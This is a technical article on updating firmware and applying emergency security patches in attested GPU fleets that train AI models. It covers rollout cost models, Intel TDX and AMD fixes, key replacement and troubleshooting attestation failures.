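The update itself takes more than an hour. NVIDIA's *DGX H100/H200 System Firmware Update Guide Version 26.03.2* gives times for one release on its own eight-GPU servers. The part of the server with the main processors takes 63 minutes if its components update in parallel and 85 minutes if they update one at a time. Within that part, the management controller alone takes almost 25 minutes and the motherboard's programmable logic takes 18. The GPU part takes 12 minutes, so updating the two parts one after the other would take between 75 and 97 minutes. A four-hour slot leaves time for draining, hardware tests,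 attestation and slow servers.

Slow servers are hard to plan for. *Cost-Aware Duration Prediction for Software Upgrades in Datacenters* (Ding, Gao and colleagues, 2026) studes them in racks at Meta that run ordinary services such as search and video. Meta's scheduler assumed the worst-case duration for every upgrade, so on average upgrades filled only 20 to 40% of the time set aside for them. Ding and colleagues built Acela, which predicts how long a firmware upgrade will take on a given server.

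Acela deliberately predicts slightly too long, because an upgrade that overruns does more harm than one that finishes early. If $y$ is the actual duration and $\hat{y}$ the predicted one, its training penalty is

$$L_\tau(y,\hat{y}) = \begin{cases} \tau\,(y-\hat{y}) & \text{if } y \ge \hat{y} \\ (1-\tau)(\hat{y}-y) & \text{if } y < \hat{y} \end{cases}$$

Acela uses $\tau = 0.95$ for six of eight firmware types. This setting penalizes a prediction that is ten minutes too short 19 times as heavily as one that is ten minutes too long. Ding and colleagues also tried standard methods that penalize both errors equally, and their predictions were too short about half the time.

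| Result at Meta | Worst-case durations | Acela |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the upgrade window in use | 37.8% | 47.1% |
| Average upgrades completed | 3,536 | 4,989 |
| Upgrades cancelled | 6.6% | 2.8% |

These figures come from nearly a million upgrades over one month. The comparison was between 151 racks with Acela and 47 without, so other differences between the two groups may explain part of the gain.

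Even the lower cancellation rate would matter in a synchronous job. If 2.8% of servers missed the deadline independently, a domain of 40 would average about one late server per round, and all 40 would finish on time in only about a third of rounds. The operator should replace a late server with a spare rather than keep the other 39 waiting. A new release may take longer than its predecessors, which Ding and colleagues identify as a risk for Acela, but the trial in step 3 gives the operator early timings.

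A reboot can also undo settings. With some optical modules, the operator must set the ConnectX-8 card's link width again after every reboot, unless they have made the setting permanent with NVIDIA's commands. A server that comes back with the right firmware but the wrong network setting might pass attestation and still be unable to train properly.

While the servers are out of service, the operator can test them for other faults. During firmware upgrades and repairs, Meta tests for silent data corruption, in which a chip gives a wrong answer without any error message. These tests cover its whole fleet every 45 to 60 days. Meta puts the rate at about one fault per 1,000 devices, which would mean around 16 GPUs in a fleet of 16,000.

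An operator could also check whether the update changed the job's numerical results by repeating a few training steps after the first updated domain rejoins. To check code changes, ByteDance's engineers go back several steps after some manual restarts and confirm that the loss, the measure of the model's error, follows exactly the same curve. Some training programs, however, don't give identical results even on unchanged servers.

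### How Meta keeps its maintenance trains moving

Meta's maintenance trains guarantee that at most one domain is out of service at a time and that every server is serviced within a fixed period. A long upgrade can spread over several cycles. A program called OpsPlanner orders overlapping tasks and can keep a server out of service until it has the required upgrades. An attested fleet could also require each server to pass attestation before it returns to service.

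OpsPlanner is also useful when a new CUDA version needs a newer driver on every server. In an attested fleet, it would be sensible to approve the new container's hash only after the last server has that driver.

Meta's maintenance trains stop automatically if too many servers are out of service, and its system removes a failing upgrade from the schedule. Meta keeps separate reserves for maintenance and for failures. An attested fleet should also count refused servers against these reserves.

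Updating Meta's whole fleet takes much longer than updating one cluster. *PIMS* (Leonhardi, Kalyvianaki and colleagues, 2026) describes the maintenance system that Meta has used for five years on millions of servers. Its rollout targets include 45 days for a new operating system and 90 days for new firmware.

A 90-day rollout could easily outlast a training run, in which case the job would run on mixed firmware throughout. It is also too slow for a fix with a 30-day grace period. If the operator updated servers at an even pace, two thirds of them, or 1,333 in the example fleet, would still have the old firmware when the verifier stopped accepting it. Security fixes therefore need a separate, faster schedule.

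PIMS aligns maintenance with fault domains, which are groups of servers that one failure can take down together, such as those sharing a power supply. It also spreads each hardware type evenly across these groups. This probably saves capacity because the same reserve can cover a failure or maintenance, and no maintenance round removes too many servers of a scarce type. Leonhardi and colleagues report that PIMS's techniques helped cut the reserve by about 15% in one quarter of 2025. The services also agree to a maintenance contract with the fleet's operators.

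Cloud customers can sometimes also choose when maintenance starts. Google Cloud's *Manage maintenance events with TPUs in All Capacity mode* explains how customers who rent Google's AI chips can start maintenance themselves on a single virtual machine, on larger blocks or on everything they have reserved. A model owner who rents an attested fleet would benefit from the same control, because it could update its acceptance rule first and then start maintenance at a checkpoint.

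### Fifty restarts or one halt

In the example fleet of 2,000 servers, a rollout that updates one 40-server domain every four hours takes 50 rounds, or 200 hours. Suppose the operator has 40 spare servers and updates them before the first round. In each round, it stops the job at a checkpoint, replaces 40 servers that still run the old firmware with the 40 updated ones, and restarts the job. It then updates the servers it removed while the job runs.

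*Keeping a Hypervisor Fleet Up to Date with Minimal Customer Disruption* (Kutlay, 2026) describes how Akamai uses much the same method for its cloud hosts. Akamai moves customers' virtual machines to a spare host that already has the new software, freeing the old host for its update.

A synchronous job has to stop for each swap, which leaves all 16,000 GPUs idle. Wan and colleagues found that recovery often takes more than ten minutes for a job on about 10,000 GPUs, so 15 minutes per stop is a reasonable guess here. The alternative is to stop the job once and update every server at the same time, which might take three hours. The next table compares the two in GPU-hours (one GPU for one hour) and adds a rollout with larger domains.

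| Approach | Lost while the job is stopped | Spares out of use | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 rounds of 40 servers | 200,000 | 64,000 | 264,000 |
| 10 rounds of 200 servers | 40,000 | 64,000 | 104,000 |
| One three-hour halt | 48,000 | 0 | 48,000 |

The halt loses far fewer GPU-hours, and this result doesn't depend on the exact assumptions. A full four-hour halt would lose 64,000 GPU-hours. The halt would have to last 12.5 hours to lose as many as the 50 restarts alone. Each restart would have to take less than 3.6 minutes for the 50 rounds to lose less time than the halt.

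Meta has a good reason to avoid such halts, since many of its jobs are urgent or have to run all the time, but a fleet with a single training job doesn't have that problem. For that fleet, the better argument against halting is that every server gets the new release at once. If 2.8% of servers failed to finish their updates, 56 would be missing when the job was due to restart, and the 40 spares couldn't replace them all. A rare firmware fault would also reach all 2,000 servers before anyone had seen it. These risks are much smaller for an update that has already run on several hundred servers for a week, and halting may well be the better choice in that case.

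Domain size matters more if the trains run continuously, as Meta's do, because the operator then has to reserve the spares all the time. Meta balances the cost of interruptions against the capacity it loses, and a simple model puts numbers on this. Let $N$ be the number of servers in the job, $d$ the number in a domain, $r$ the length of a restart and $T$ the time for a full cycle, both in hours. With eight GPUs per server, one cycle costs

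$$C(d) = 8dT + 8N \cdot \frac{N}{d} \cdot r$$

The first term is the reserved capacity and the second is the loss from restarts. Their sum is smallest when $d = N\sqrt{r/T}$. For 2,000 servers, 15-minute restarts and a 30-day cycle, this gives a domain of about 37 servers, close to the 40 in the example. If restarts took four times as long, the best domain would be twice as large.

Attestation could make restarts longer. If the operator rebuilds the environment on every server, all 2,000 have to attest and receive keys again. ByteDance's measurements suggest how much time an operator might save by avoiding this. On 16,384 GPUs, requeuing and restarting a job after a code change took 768 seconds, while updating the code in place took 65 seconds. An attested fleet could leave the protected environments running on the 1,960 servers that stay in the job and attest the 40 new ones before the job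 stops. This is an inference, and the approach works only if the model owner accepts the earlier attestation results of the servers that stay.

### Waiting for the next failure

Large jobs stop often even without maintenance, and the operator can use those stops to swap servers. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* reports 466 interruptions in 54 days of training on about 16,000 GPUs. Of these, 47 were planned and 419 were unexpected, or about one unexpected interruption every 3.1 hours. Automation handled nearly all of the unexpected ones, and engineers had to intervene significantly only three times.

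There were slightly fewer planned interruptions than the one a day that Meta reports for maintenance, perhaps because the 419 unplanned interruptions include some maintenance on individual servers.

ByteDance stops a job immediately for an urgent bug fix, but its ByteRobust system holds less important changes until the next failure and applies them during recovery. If no failure occurs within a set time, such as 24 hours, ByteRobust applies the changes anyway. It does this for code and software versions, so extending the method to firmware is an inference. The main difference is that firmware takes too long to install during a restart, so the operator has to update the spares beforehand and use the restart only to swap them in.

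If the example fleet failed as often as the Llama 3 job did, and at random, each round would take four hours for the updates and then an average of 3.1 hours waiting for the next failure. Fifty rounds would take about 355 hours, or 15 days instead of eight, but the operator would avoid nearly all of the 200,000 GPU-hours lost to planned restarts. The 40 spares would still be unavailable for other work, a loss of about 113,000 GPU-hours over the 15 days if the operator wouldn't otherwise have kept them.

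At this failure rate, the chance of a full day without a failure is about 0.04%, so the 24-hour limit would almost never matter. Smaller jobs fail less often. *TrainMover* (2024), a paper on handling interruptions in training, cites Meta's figure of 7.9 hours between failures for a job on 1,024 GPUs. At that rate, about 5% of waits would reach the limit. Larger jobs should have even more opportunities to update. *Sparing Strategies to Minimize Reliability Impact on Large Training Jobs* (Quirk, Lennie and Ardestani, 2026) puts Llama 4 Behemoth at 32,000 H100 GPUs, twice the size of the Llama 3 job.

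The Llama 3 log is more than two years old, and newer fleets may be more reliable. If failures came half as often, the rollout would take about 21 days, which still fits within a 30-day grace period.

Using failures in this way makes them harder to diagnose. If the job fails again just after 40 servers with new firmware join it, engineers can't tell at once whether the original fault or the update caused it. When ByteDance changes code, it avoids this problem by keeping the same machines where it can. For firmware, the operator could leave the 40 old servers untouched until the job has run normally for a while, and swap them back in if it fails. This would make each round longer.

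The operator also needs spares for machine failures. Wan and colleagues assume that machines fail independently and keep enough spares to cover 99% of cases, which is only four for a job on 1,024 machines. A faulty release breaks that assumption, so the operator should keep the 40 servers for the rollout in addition to the usual spares.

### Going back to the old firmware

Rollback is routine for training code, and it resolved about 9% of failures across 19 large jobs at ByteDance. Rolling back firmware takes each server out of service again for more than an hour, and it works only if the verifier still accepts the old version. NVIDIA tells operators to preserve the old values when they change the guest's software. The same precaution makes sense for firmware, and the operator should also keep the old installation files and certificates.

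Anti-rollback can make it impossible to return to earlier firmware. Besides the limit that HGX Hopper firmware 1.8.0 imposes on confidential use, NVIDIA's *Networking ConnectX-8 Firmware Release Notes* state that the network card cannot go back to any version before 40.45.1020. The operator has to check for such limits before the trial in step 3, because even the trial servers may be unable to go back.

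A rollback limit on one component can leave a server with a combination of firmware versions that nobody planned. NVIDIA's March 2026 release for DGX servers contains version 1.9.0 of the GPU firmware package. If this package follows the same numbering as the HGX bundles, a confidential server updated from 1.7.1 couldn't restore its old GPU firmware, although it might be able to restore its old BIOS. The server would then match neither the old bundle nor the new one, and a rule that accepts only tested bundles would reject it.

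The operator can prepare for this by testing that combination before the rollout and publishing its reference values with the others. If the vendor's required order permits, it can also install the irreversible component last, so that a fault in the earlier components would appear while the server could still be rolled back completely.

Restoring the old firmware doesn't repair damage to the model. Meta warns that when silent data corruption affects the gradients, the values used to update the model, one faulty chip can spread errors through the whole cluster, and engineers may not notice for weeks or months. If new firmware caused such errors, every checkpoint since the first updated server joined the job would be suspect. The operator should therefore keep the last checkpoint from before the rollout, even after retiring the old reference values.

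## Responding to an emergency patch during a run

A planned rollout in small groups takes eight days or more. If a vendor discloses a serious flaw during a training run, the operator may not have that long. Within hours, the operator needs to know whether an attacker can reach the flaw in this fleet, what installing the fix involves, and when attestation will show that a server has it.

### Whether an attacker can reach the flaw

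A flaw can be serious in one fleet and unreachable in another. *Security Assessment of Intel TDX with Support for Live Migration* (Swidowski, Moghimi et al., 2026) describes the five TDX flaws that Google's review found and Intel disclosed on 10 February 2026. The worst lets a malicious host take over a protected guest, but only if the guest allows migration from one server to another.

A guest's evidence shows whether the guest allows migration. So a model owner could have blocked the worst flaw that same day, without a patch, by refusing keys to migratable guests and shutting down any that already had them. Swidowski and colleagues recommend checking this setting until the fix has reached every server. A training job probably loses little by giving up migration, since it can restart from a checkpoint on other machines.

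But this was only a stopgap. The other four flaws expose the TDX module's own memory, and a malicious host can exploit at least one of them through a guest it creates itself, regardless of how the training guests are configured.

If a fleet needs migration, its migration policy should set a minimum SVN for the destination. Otherwise, a guest could pass attestation on a patched server and then move to an unpatched one, which can easily happen by accident when only half the fleet has the fix.

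Whether an attacker can reach a flaw also depends on whom the model owner trusts. Intel's description of the TDX flaws it disclosed in August 2026 suggests that an attacker needs privileged software inside a protected guest. A company that trains on its own servers, and starts only one approved guest on each, could reasonably treat these flaws as hard to reach. A model owner who rents the servers can't, because a hostile operator can start any guest it likes.

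### What installing the fix involves

For each flaw in a TCB recovery, Intel lists a remedy type for every affected processor. The next table gives the main types for servers with TDX. A warm reset restarts the server without cutting its power, while a cold reset turns the power off and on again. Either reset shuts down every guest virtual machine on the server.

| Intel's code | What the operator installs | Can guests keep running? | When attestation can show the fix |
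|---|---|---|---|
| TDX_M | A new TDX module | Yes, if the host software supports live updates | After the live update, or otherwise after a warm reset |
| MCU_OSPL_TDX_TCBR | Microcode that the operating system loads | Yes, on the same condition | After the live update, or otherwise after a warm reset |
| MCU_BIOS_TCBR | A BIOS containing new microcode | No | After the server restarts with the new BIOS |
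| ACM_BIOS | A BIOS containing new start-up code signed by Intel | No | After a cold reset |
| ACM_SINIT | New code for Intel's Trusted Execution Technology | No | After a cold reset, although the fix can take effect earlier |

If the host can use neither a live update nor a warm reset for OS-loaded microcode, Intel tells operators to install a new BIOS.

One recovery can include several kinds of fix. On Sapphire Rapids servers, recovery 20 required a new TDX module for three flaws and a new BIOS for a fourth. An operator whose host supported live updates could have fixed the first three without stopping the job, but the server would not have counted as up to date until it had the new BIOS and had restarted. It makes sense to install the quick fixes immediately and plan the outage around the slowest one.

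Intel's table doesn't cover GPU or switch updates, which operators should expect to interrupt the run. A server can't reload its GPU driver while the training job is using the GPUs. Operators should also plan for a reset after updating GPU or NVSwitch firmware, and check the release notes to see whether the server needs a full power cycle.

### Fixes that work before attestation shows them

A fix protects a server as soon as the server is running it, but a verifier may not recognise the fix until much later. For example, Intel released the microcode for the Xeon 6 flaw of August 2026 before the matching TCB recovery. Until that recovery takes place, a verifier that checks servers against Intel's list of current versions will not label one out of date for lacking the new microcode.

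The same thing happened with the February flaws. According to Swidowski and colleagues, Intel supplied fixed TDX modules to customers between September and December 2025, but planned to start the TCB recovery only after the disclosure on 10 February. Operators who installed the module early were protected for one to five months before Intel's labels could reflect it.

This delay is reasonable, since an earlier list would have alerted attackers to the flaw in the old module. But it means an operator has to keep its own record of which servers have the fix. A company that owns its servers can act on that record, while a model owner who rents them has to trust the operator's record or find a version field that the fix changed, such as the module's SVN.

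The owner should also be careful when tightening the acceptance rule. If the rule requires a version that servers can report only after a BIOS update, it will reject servers that already have a working fix. During an emergency, this could stop the job without improving security.

### An Intel fix and an AMD fix

Google researchers reported both the February 2026 TDX flaws and the flaw in AMD's bulletin 3019 to the vendors. Both could let someone who controls the host break a guest's protection, but the fixes had very different effects on running jobs.

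| | Intel's TDX flaws | AMD bulletin 3019 |
|---|---|---|
| Where the flaw was | The TDX module | The processor's check on microcode updates |
| When the vendor supplied the fix | September to December 2025 | Mid-December 2024 for Milan and Genoa |
| When the vendor disclosed the flaw | 10 February 2026 | 3 February 2025 |
| What attestation needed | A new module, loaded live or after a warm reset | A new BIOS and a reboot |
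| Could a job continue while its servers were patched? | Yes, if the host supported it | Not if the owner wanted attestation to confirm the fix |

AMD's fix required new microcode on every affected processor and new SEV firmware on some. AMD gave server makers the Milan package on 13 December 2024 and the Genoa package on 16 December, about seven weeks before it published the bulletin. The makers then had to turn these packages into BIOS releases for their servers. An operator that received and installed the BIOS in January could have responded to the bulletin just by raising the minimum versions in its acceptance rule.

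Operators with newer Turin processors had less warning. AMD added these processors to the bulletin on 7 April 2025, two months after first publishing it, and was aiming to release their fix that month. An operator who had concluded in February that its Turin servers were unaffected would have had to reassess them, so it's worth rechecking a bulletin for several months.

Servers that fall behind on routine BIOS updates can lose the option of a quick microcode fix in the next emergency. According to the bulletin, a Milan server needs at least BIOS package 1.0.0.F to load later microcode while running, and the processor raises a fault if an operator tries this on an older BIOS. AMD gives similar minimums for Genoa and Turin.

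In February, mainline Linux did not yet support live updates of the TDX module on Intel servers. Operators on the standard kernel had to use a warm reset unless they or their Linux supplier had added the feature. Dave Hansen, who maintains this part of Linux, submitted it for Linux 7.2 on 15 June, writing that TDX users wanted to install security updates without rebooting (Hansen, *x86/tdx for 7.2-rc1*, 2026). Linux 7.2 came out on 16 August (Linux Journal, *Linux Kernel 7.2 Officially Released*, 2026), 187 days after Intel disclosed the February flaws and five days after it disclosed the next set.

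The operator needs this support before an emergency starts, because installing a new host kernel normally means restarting the server. Linux can start a new kernel without a full reboot, but the switch clears the TDX module's state, so guests from the old kernel can't resume under the new one (Shahar, 2026, *Preserving TDX module during kexec with live update*).

### How a live update works

A live update replaces the TDX module while the guests stay in memory. Gao (2026), in *Runtime TDX module update support*, introduces the Linux patches for it. The update works as follows:

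1. The kernel stops other work on every processor core, which pauses all the guests. Until the update ends, the cores may make only those calls to the module that belong to the update.
2. The old module shuts down and saves the information that its replacement will need, called handoff data, in protected memory that the kernel can't read.
3. A separate protected program, the loader, installs the new module.
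4. Each core initialises the new module.
5. The new module reads the handoff data and restores the old module's state.
6. The cores return to normal work and the guests resume.

Gao (2026) explains that all the cores must finish each step before any starts the next. The handoff data is essential because a module that started from scratch would be in a slightly different state and could not run the existing guests (Gao, 2026).

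The format of the handoff data can change between releases. Each module can read its own format and several older ones, according to Gao, so a server that has missed many updates may not be able to go straight to the newest module. The Linux kernel documentation and Gao's patches list other conditions:

- The new module must work with the kernel without requiring any changes to it.
- The module must support the server's processor model.
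- The loader and the running module must both meet the minimum versions that Intel sets for the new release.
- Only the third part of the module's version number may change, as in an update from 1.5.16 to 1.5.24.
- The module's update log must have room for another entry. If the log is full, the operator has to reboot the server to clear it.

Linux leaves most of these checks to the update software. *Document TDX module update* (Gao, 2026) calls the feature "thorny" and intends it only for well-informed administrators. If the operator chooses an incompatible module or the file is corrupt, the update can fail and kill every guest on the server. Gao considers this unlikely, but recovery requires a reboot, so an operator should save a checkpoint before starting and keep spare servers ready.

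A reboot brings back the module stored with the BIOS, so a training server that crashes after being patched could return with the old flaw unless the operator has set it to load the new module at start-up.

### Updating while a guest is starting

Live updates are a known hazard for guests that the host is still building. As the host loads a guest into protected memory, the TDX module measures each piece and adds it to a running hash. If an update interrupts this process, the final hash can be wrong, and the guest may then fail attestation even though nobody has tampered with it.

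Intel warned of this in its documentation and advised that hosts not update the module during a build. In an October 2025 exchange quoted by Hansen (2025), an Intel engineer confirmed that the problem remained and traced it to internal data in the module's cryptography library. The same hazard applies to guests during migration (Gao, 2026).

Gao proposed a guard in *Reject updates during compatibility-sensitive operations* (2026). The kernel would have the TDX module check for a build in progress and reject the update if it found one. The update software could then try again, but a host that keeps starting guests could block the update indefinitely. Gao decided against letting the error happen because it would then be harder to detect and recover from.

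Hansen objected that the patch complicated a simple piece of code, and wrote in May 2026 that he would probably drop it for now. The guard is not on the list of changes he submitted for Linux 7.2 in June, so operators on that release have to prevent the clash themselves.

A training fleet with one guest per server can do this fairly easily by updating the module only when the guest is already running. However, automatic recovery may start a replacement guest at any moment after a failure, including during an update. The recovery and update software should share a lock so that neither can start while the other is working on the same server. If a guest fails attestation after an update, the operator should rebuild it before looking for an attack.

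### Continue, patch live, drain or halt

The choice between these responses depends partly on how long servers stay exposed. One way to measure exposure is in server-hours, where one server-hour is one unpatched server running for one hour.

In the example fleet, the operator replaces 40 of the job's 2,000 servers every four hours. If the 40 spares already have the fix at the start, 1,960 unpatched servers remain after the first swap, 1,920 after the second and none after the fiftieth. The total exposure is

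$$4 \times \sum_{k=1}^{50} (2000 - 40k) = 196{,}000 \text{ server-hours}$$

In an emergency, the spares probably don't have the fix yet. Updating them first takes another four hours and adds 8,000 server-hours.

The next table compares this with the other options. The live update starts with a one-hour trial on a few servers, and then the operator updates 100 servers every ten minutes. Both drained rollouts start with patched spares, and the second needs 200.

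| Response | Time until no unpatched server is in the job | Exposure in server-hours | Cost to the job in GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue for 30 days | 30 days | 1,440,000 | None |
| Patch live | About 4 hours | About 5,200 | Very small, unless an update fails |
| Drain 40 servers at a time | 196 hours | 196,000 | 264,000 |
| Drain 200 servers at a time | 36 hours | 36,000 | 104,000 |
| Halt for three hours | Immediate | Close to zero | 48,000 |

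Halting the run brings exposure close to zero only if the operator shuts down the guests. A paused guest still has the keys and weights in memory, where an attacker could use the flaw to read them.

Patching live is the best option if the fix and the host allow it. Each group's update pauses the whole synchronous job, but if each pause lasted one second, 20 pauses would lose only about 90 GPU-hours. A failed update is worse because it crashes the job, and a 15-minute restart loses 4,000 GPU-hours, assuming the operator has just saved a checkpoint. Live patching would still lose fewer GPU-hours than the halt unless it caused more than 12 restarts. With 20 groups, it would cause that many on average only if nearly 1% of servers failed to update.

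When the fix needs a new BIOS, halting is better than draining on both measures in the table. Swapping servers only when the job fails anyway would make draining less disruptive, but it would raise the exposure to about 348,000 server-hours and keep unpatched servers in the job for 14.5 days.

The earlier example valued the weights at 200 days of the whole fleet's time, or 76.8 million GPU-hours. At that value, a halt that uses 48,000 GPU-hours is worthwhile if it removes a chance of theft greater than 1 in 1,600. At the same invented attack rate of 1 in 10,000 per day, the slower rollout would carry a theft risk of about 1 in 690 if an attacker could use any unpatched server, or about 1 in 1,380 if the risk fell in proportion to the number of unpatched servers. The halt is worthwhile in both cases, although only narrowly in the second.

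How to measure exposure during a rollout depends on the attacker. Unpatched server-hours are a fair measure when an intruder has access to one rack and doesn't choose which servers get patched last. A hostile data centre operator needs only one unpatched server, so an owner who doesn't trust the operator should judge the rollout by when the last server gets the fix.

The risk of a faulty patch is a better reason to hesitate. If an untested patch had a 10% chance of stopping the fleet for five days, the expected loss would be 192,000 GPU-hours, four times the loss from the halt. The operator could shut down the guests and test the patch on a few servers before installing it everywhere. Each hour of waiting would lose 16,000 GPU-hours, so a test that halved the risk would justify up to six hours of delay. The weights would be safe during the test because no server would have them in memory.

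Continuing to train makes sense when an attacker can't reach the flaw, or when the worst outcome is a crash. If no fix exists yet, the only alternative may be to stop the job. An owner who continues without a fix accepts the risk of theft until the vendor releases one, and should compare that risk with the cost of stopping.

### Replacing keys after a flaw

A patch prevents future attacks, but an attacker who has already used the flaw to copy the model weights still has them. The attacker may also have keys or passwords that still work after every server is patched. Swidowski and colleagues list login credentials, storage keys and the details of encrypted connections among the secrets an attacker could take from a guest's memory.

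How much the owner should replace depends on what the flaw lets an attacker do. Vendors usually rate each flaw for its effect on confidentiality, integrity and availability. The three TDX flaws in Intel's August 2026 advisory include one of each kind. The responses in this table are a judgement based on those effects, not Intel's advice.

| What an attacker could do | Intel's August example | Attest every server again? | Replace keys? | Distrust checkpoints? |
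|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crash the system | CVE-2026-20775 | Yes, after patching | No | No |
| Read protected data | CVE-2026-20705 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Read and change protected data | CVE-2026-20885 | Yes | Yes | Yes, if there are signs of an attack |

If the owner sends a replacement key to a server that still has the flaw, an attacker can steal that key too. The owner should wait until the server has the fix, then restart its guest and check fresh evidence against the stricter rule before releasing the new key.

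Even after a successful live update, the guest has to restart before it gets new keys. An operator could patch all 2,000 servers live to stop further attacks, then restart the guests together at the next checkpoint. If the restart took 15 minutes, the fleet would lose 4,000 GPU-hours, one twelfth as much as in the three-hour halt. Repeating attestation on every server could make the restart somewhat longer.

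Replacing keys is harder during a drained rollout. Unpatched servers in a synchronous job still need the current weights to do their share of the work, so the job would stop if they didn't receive the new keys. But giving them the new keys would expose those keys to the same flaw. The owner has to wait until the last unpatched server leaves to replace the keys, which is another reason to prefer a halt for a flaw that exposes memory.

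Even after the owner changes the storage key, an attacker who has the old one can still decrypt any checkpoint encrypted with it. The owner should therefore re-encrypt stored checkpoints with the new key and delete the old copies. This won't protect copies the attacker has already taken, but the new key will protect later checkpoints, which are usually more valuable because the model has had more training.

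Some attacks target the private key a machine uses to prove its identity. In *How to recover trust in Intel TDX platform* (Elod), a user of Intel's forum asks how to recover if someone extracts this key, a possibility the user attributes to the TEE.fail research paper. An attacker with the key might be able to forge evidence, so a new attestation from the machine would prove nothing. Intel issues new certificates for these keys with each TCB recovery, but they would help only if the attacker couldn't extract the new key in the same way. Until the new key is safe from that attack, the owner should block the machine by its identity, whatever versions it reports.

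### When to distrust a checkpoint

If a flaw lets an attacker change memory, the attacker could have altered the model during training as well as stolen its weights, for instance by making it respond badly to a particular phrase. Every checkpoint saved since then could contain the alteration, and patching the servers would not remove it.

Discarding every checkpoint from servers that had the flaw is rarely practical, though it would be the cautious response. Google found the February flaws in the TDX module that was current in mid-2025, so a run that started that autumn might have had them from its first day, in which case the owner would have to discard the whole run. Swidowski and colleagues report no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaws against Google's own customers, which offers some reassurance, but only to those customers.

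It seems more reasonable to discard checkpoints only when there are signs of an attack, such as an unexplained change to a guest or a sudden shift in the training results. If the owner can date the first sign, the owner should go back to the last checkpoint before that date. Even then, losing ten days of training on the example fleet would waste 3.84 million GPU-hours, 80 times as many as the halt.

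An owner with weaker suspicions can rerun parts of the training on patched servers and compare the results with the saved checkpoints. This works best if the attacker interfered often. An owner who divides the suspect period into 100 parts and reruns ten at random has a 10% chance of detecting an attacker who altered one part, and about a 90% chance if the attacker altered 20. The rerun should use the same drivers and libraries where possible, so that rounding differences don't make an unaltered checkpoint look suspicious.

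## Finding out why a server fails the check

A failed attestation can be a sign of an attack, but it often has a more ordinary cause. The server may have an outdated component, or a legitimate change that nobody added to the reference values. The server may also be fine and the verifier's data wrong. An engineer who can't tell these causes apart risks shutting down healthy servers or letting an attacker through.

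### Four checks in order

Before trying again, the engineer should save the failed evidence, the random number and the collateral that the verifier used. The engineer can then narrow down the cause with four checks.

| Check | Harmless reasons for a failure | Warning signs |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Signature and freshness | A corrupted report, a software bug or a missing root certificate file | The signature fails repeatedly, or the evidence contains an old random number |
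| 2. Collateral | Expired data, a stale cache or a mistake in the vendor's list | The vendor has revoked a certificate |
| 3. Named version | A missed update, or a new driver that nobody has loaded yet | The version differs from the one the operator installed, and nobody knows why |
| 4. Individual measurement | Missing reference values, developer mode or a known hardware repair | A supported version gives a mismatch that no known change explains |

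The order matters because each check depends on the ones before it. A version number is weak evidence unless the signature is valid, and a current version can look outdated if the verifier's list is wrong. The version also determines which reference values apply, so an engineer can learn little from a measurement mismatch before confirming the version.

NVIDIA's advice depends on why the GPU failed the check. If the signature or random number is wrong, the user should fetch the evidence again. If NVIDIA has revoked a certificate in the GPU's chain, the user should stop using the device. A measurement mismatch can come from developer mode or an unsupported driver. If the mismatch persists in production mode with supported versions, NVIDIA advises replacing the system.

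Logging the verifier's error code, rather than only "failed", can save time in finding the cause. NVIDIA's hosted verifier returns 5001 if it can't check whether a certificate has been revoked, possibly because of a network fault. It returns 5002 if a certificate has been revoked, which is a reason to stop using the GPU.

It also helps to see which servers failed together. An expired certificate tends to affect every server that uses the same verifier, while a mistake in a vendor's list affects one processor model. If 200 servers fail after a BIOS update, the engineer can group them by measured value. If 199 have the same new hash and one has a different hash, the 199 probably have a release that nobody approved, and the other needs a separate investigation. A matching hash doesn't rule out an attack, since an attacker who controlled the update system could alter all 200 in the same way.

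### Missing evidence and bad signatures

Sometimes a server fails the check because it can't produce evidence. On 29 August 2025, this happened to every confidential virtual machine on one server at Phala, a cloud provider. Phala's *2025-08-29 prod6 attestation generation failure* (2025) attributes the failure to a network fault that stopped Intel's quote generation service, a host program that guests need to get signed evidence. The service had sent malformed requests to the certificate cache, which returned a "not found" error. The log message was "No certificate data for this platform", which looks like a problem with the server's identity.

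Phala restarted the service and restored attestation after 201 minutes. It had no alert for this service, so it learned of the failure from a customer 71 minutes after the first error. In a training fleet, such a fault might go unnoticed until a running job had to restart and request keys again.

The verifier can also pass a server that should fail. CIRCL's *CVE-2023-3674 (GCVE-0-2023-3674)* (2023) describes a flaw in Keylime, an open-source attestation system. When a signature failed to validate, Keylime's verifier could log an error without marking the machine as untrusted. An operator can test for this kind of fault by sending the verifier a report with a corrupted signature.

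### Expired data at Azure

*Azure THIM has expired* (Curtis, 22 May 2025) reported that a company's services could not start because attestation was failing. THIM is the Azure service that caches Intel's collateral. The error message indicated an expired certificate, and the cached data dated from 2023.

The cause was probably the expiry of the certificate Intel uses to sign its lists. In *Intel SGX TCB Signing Certificate Expiry on May 21, 2025*, Kimura had noted that it would expire at 10:50 GMT on 21 May, which was about 35 hours before Curtis posted. Intel issued a new certificate, and Kimura's service kept working. Azure's old data would still have come with the old certificate, although no reply to Curtis confirms this.

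In August 2024, Malepati found that Azure's cache was returning data that had expired on 29 March 2023 (*Expired SGX Attestation Collateral from Azure THIM*). Microsoft attributed this to its default baseline, which was still list 14 when Intel's latest was 16. Some verifiers apparently accepted data past its update date, but not an expired certificate.

An operator can tell this kind of failure from an attack by requesting the same data from Azure and directly from Intel and comparing the dates, as Malepati did. The operator can then check the saved evidence against the fresh data. If the evidence now passes, the fault was in the cache. If it fails with an "out of date" label, the fresh list may be stricter than the old one, and the server may need a patch. Microsoft uses separate error messages for a machine below Azure's baseline and for invalid data from the cache.

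Operators can avoid the problem by tracking every expiry date, including those of the certificates. For example, a list downloaded on 10 May 2025 with the old certificate would have been valid for 30 days, until 9 June, but the certificate expired on 21 May. Kimura asked Intel which date counts, and the safe choice is the earlier one.

Switching off the expiry check would stop the errors, but it could also let forged evidence through. TEE.fail introduced a bot that produced fake evidence with a genuine Intel key. Intel responded by updating its revocation lists, but warned that the sample verification tool supplied with the bot would still accept the fakes because it used an old saved list.

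Outdated verification software can also cause sudden failures. Cohen reported on Intel's forum that errors began one week on Azure machines running version 1.16 of Intel's attestation libraries. Upgrading to version 1.23 stopped the errors, but Cohen never found out what had changed.

### Mistakes in Intel's lists and software

Intel's error in TCB recovery 19 made some servers look unpatched even though they had the required microcode. According to Scott_R_Intel, the correction planned for 8 August 2025 covered Ice Lake server processors, the related Xeon D, and Coffee Lake, with other affected products to follow. Only verifiers that requested the early list, or list 19 by number, had the problem.

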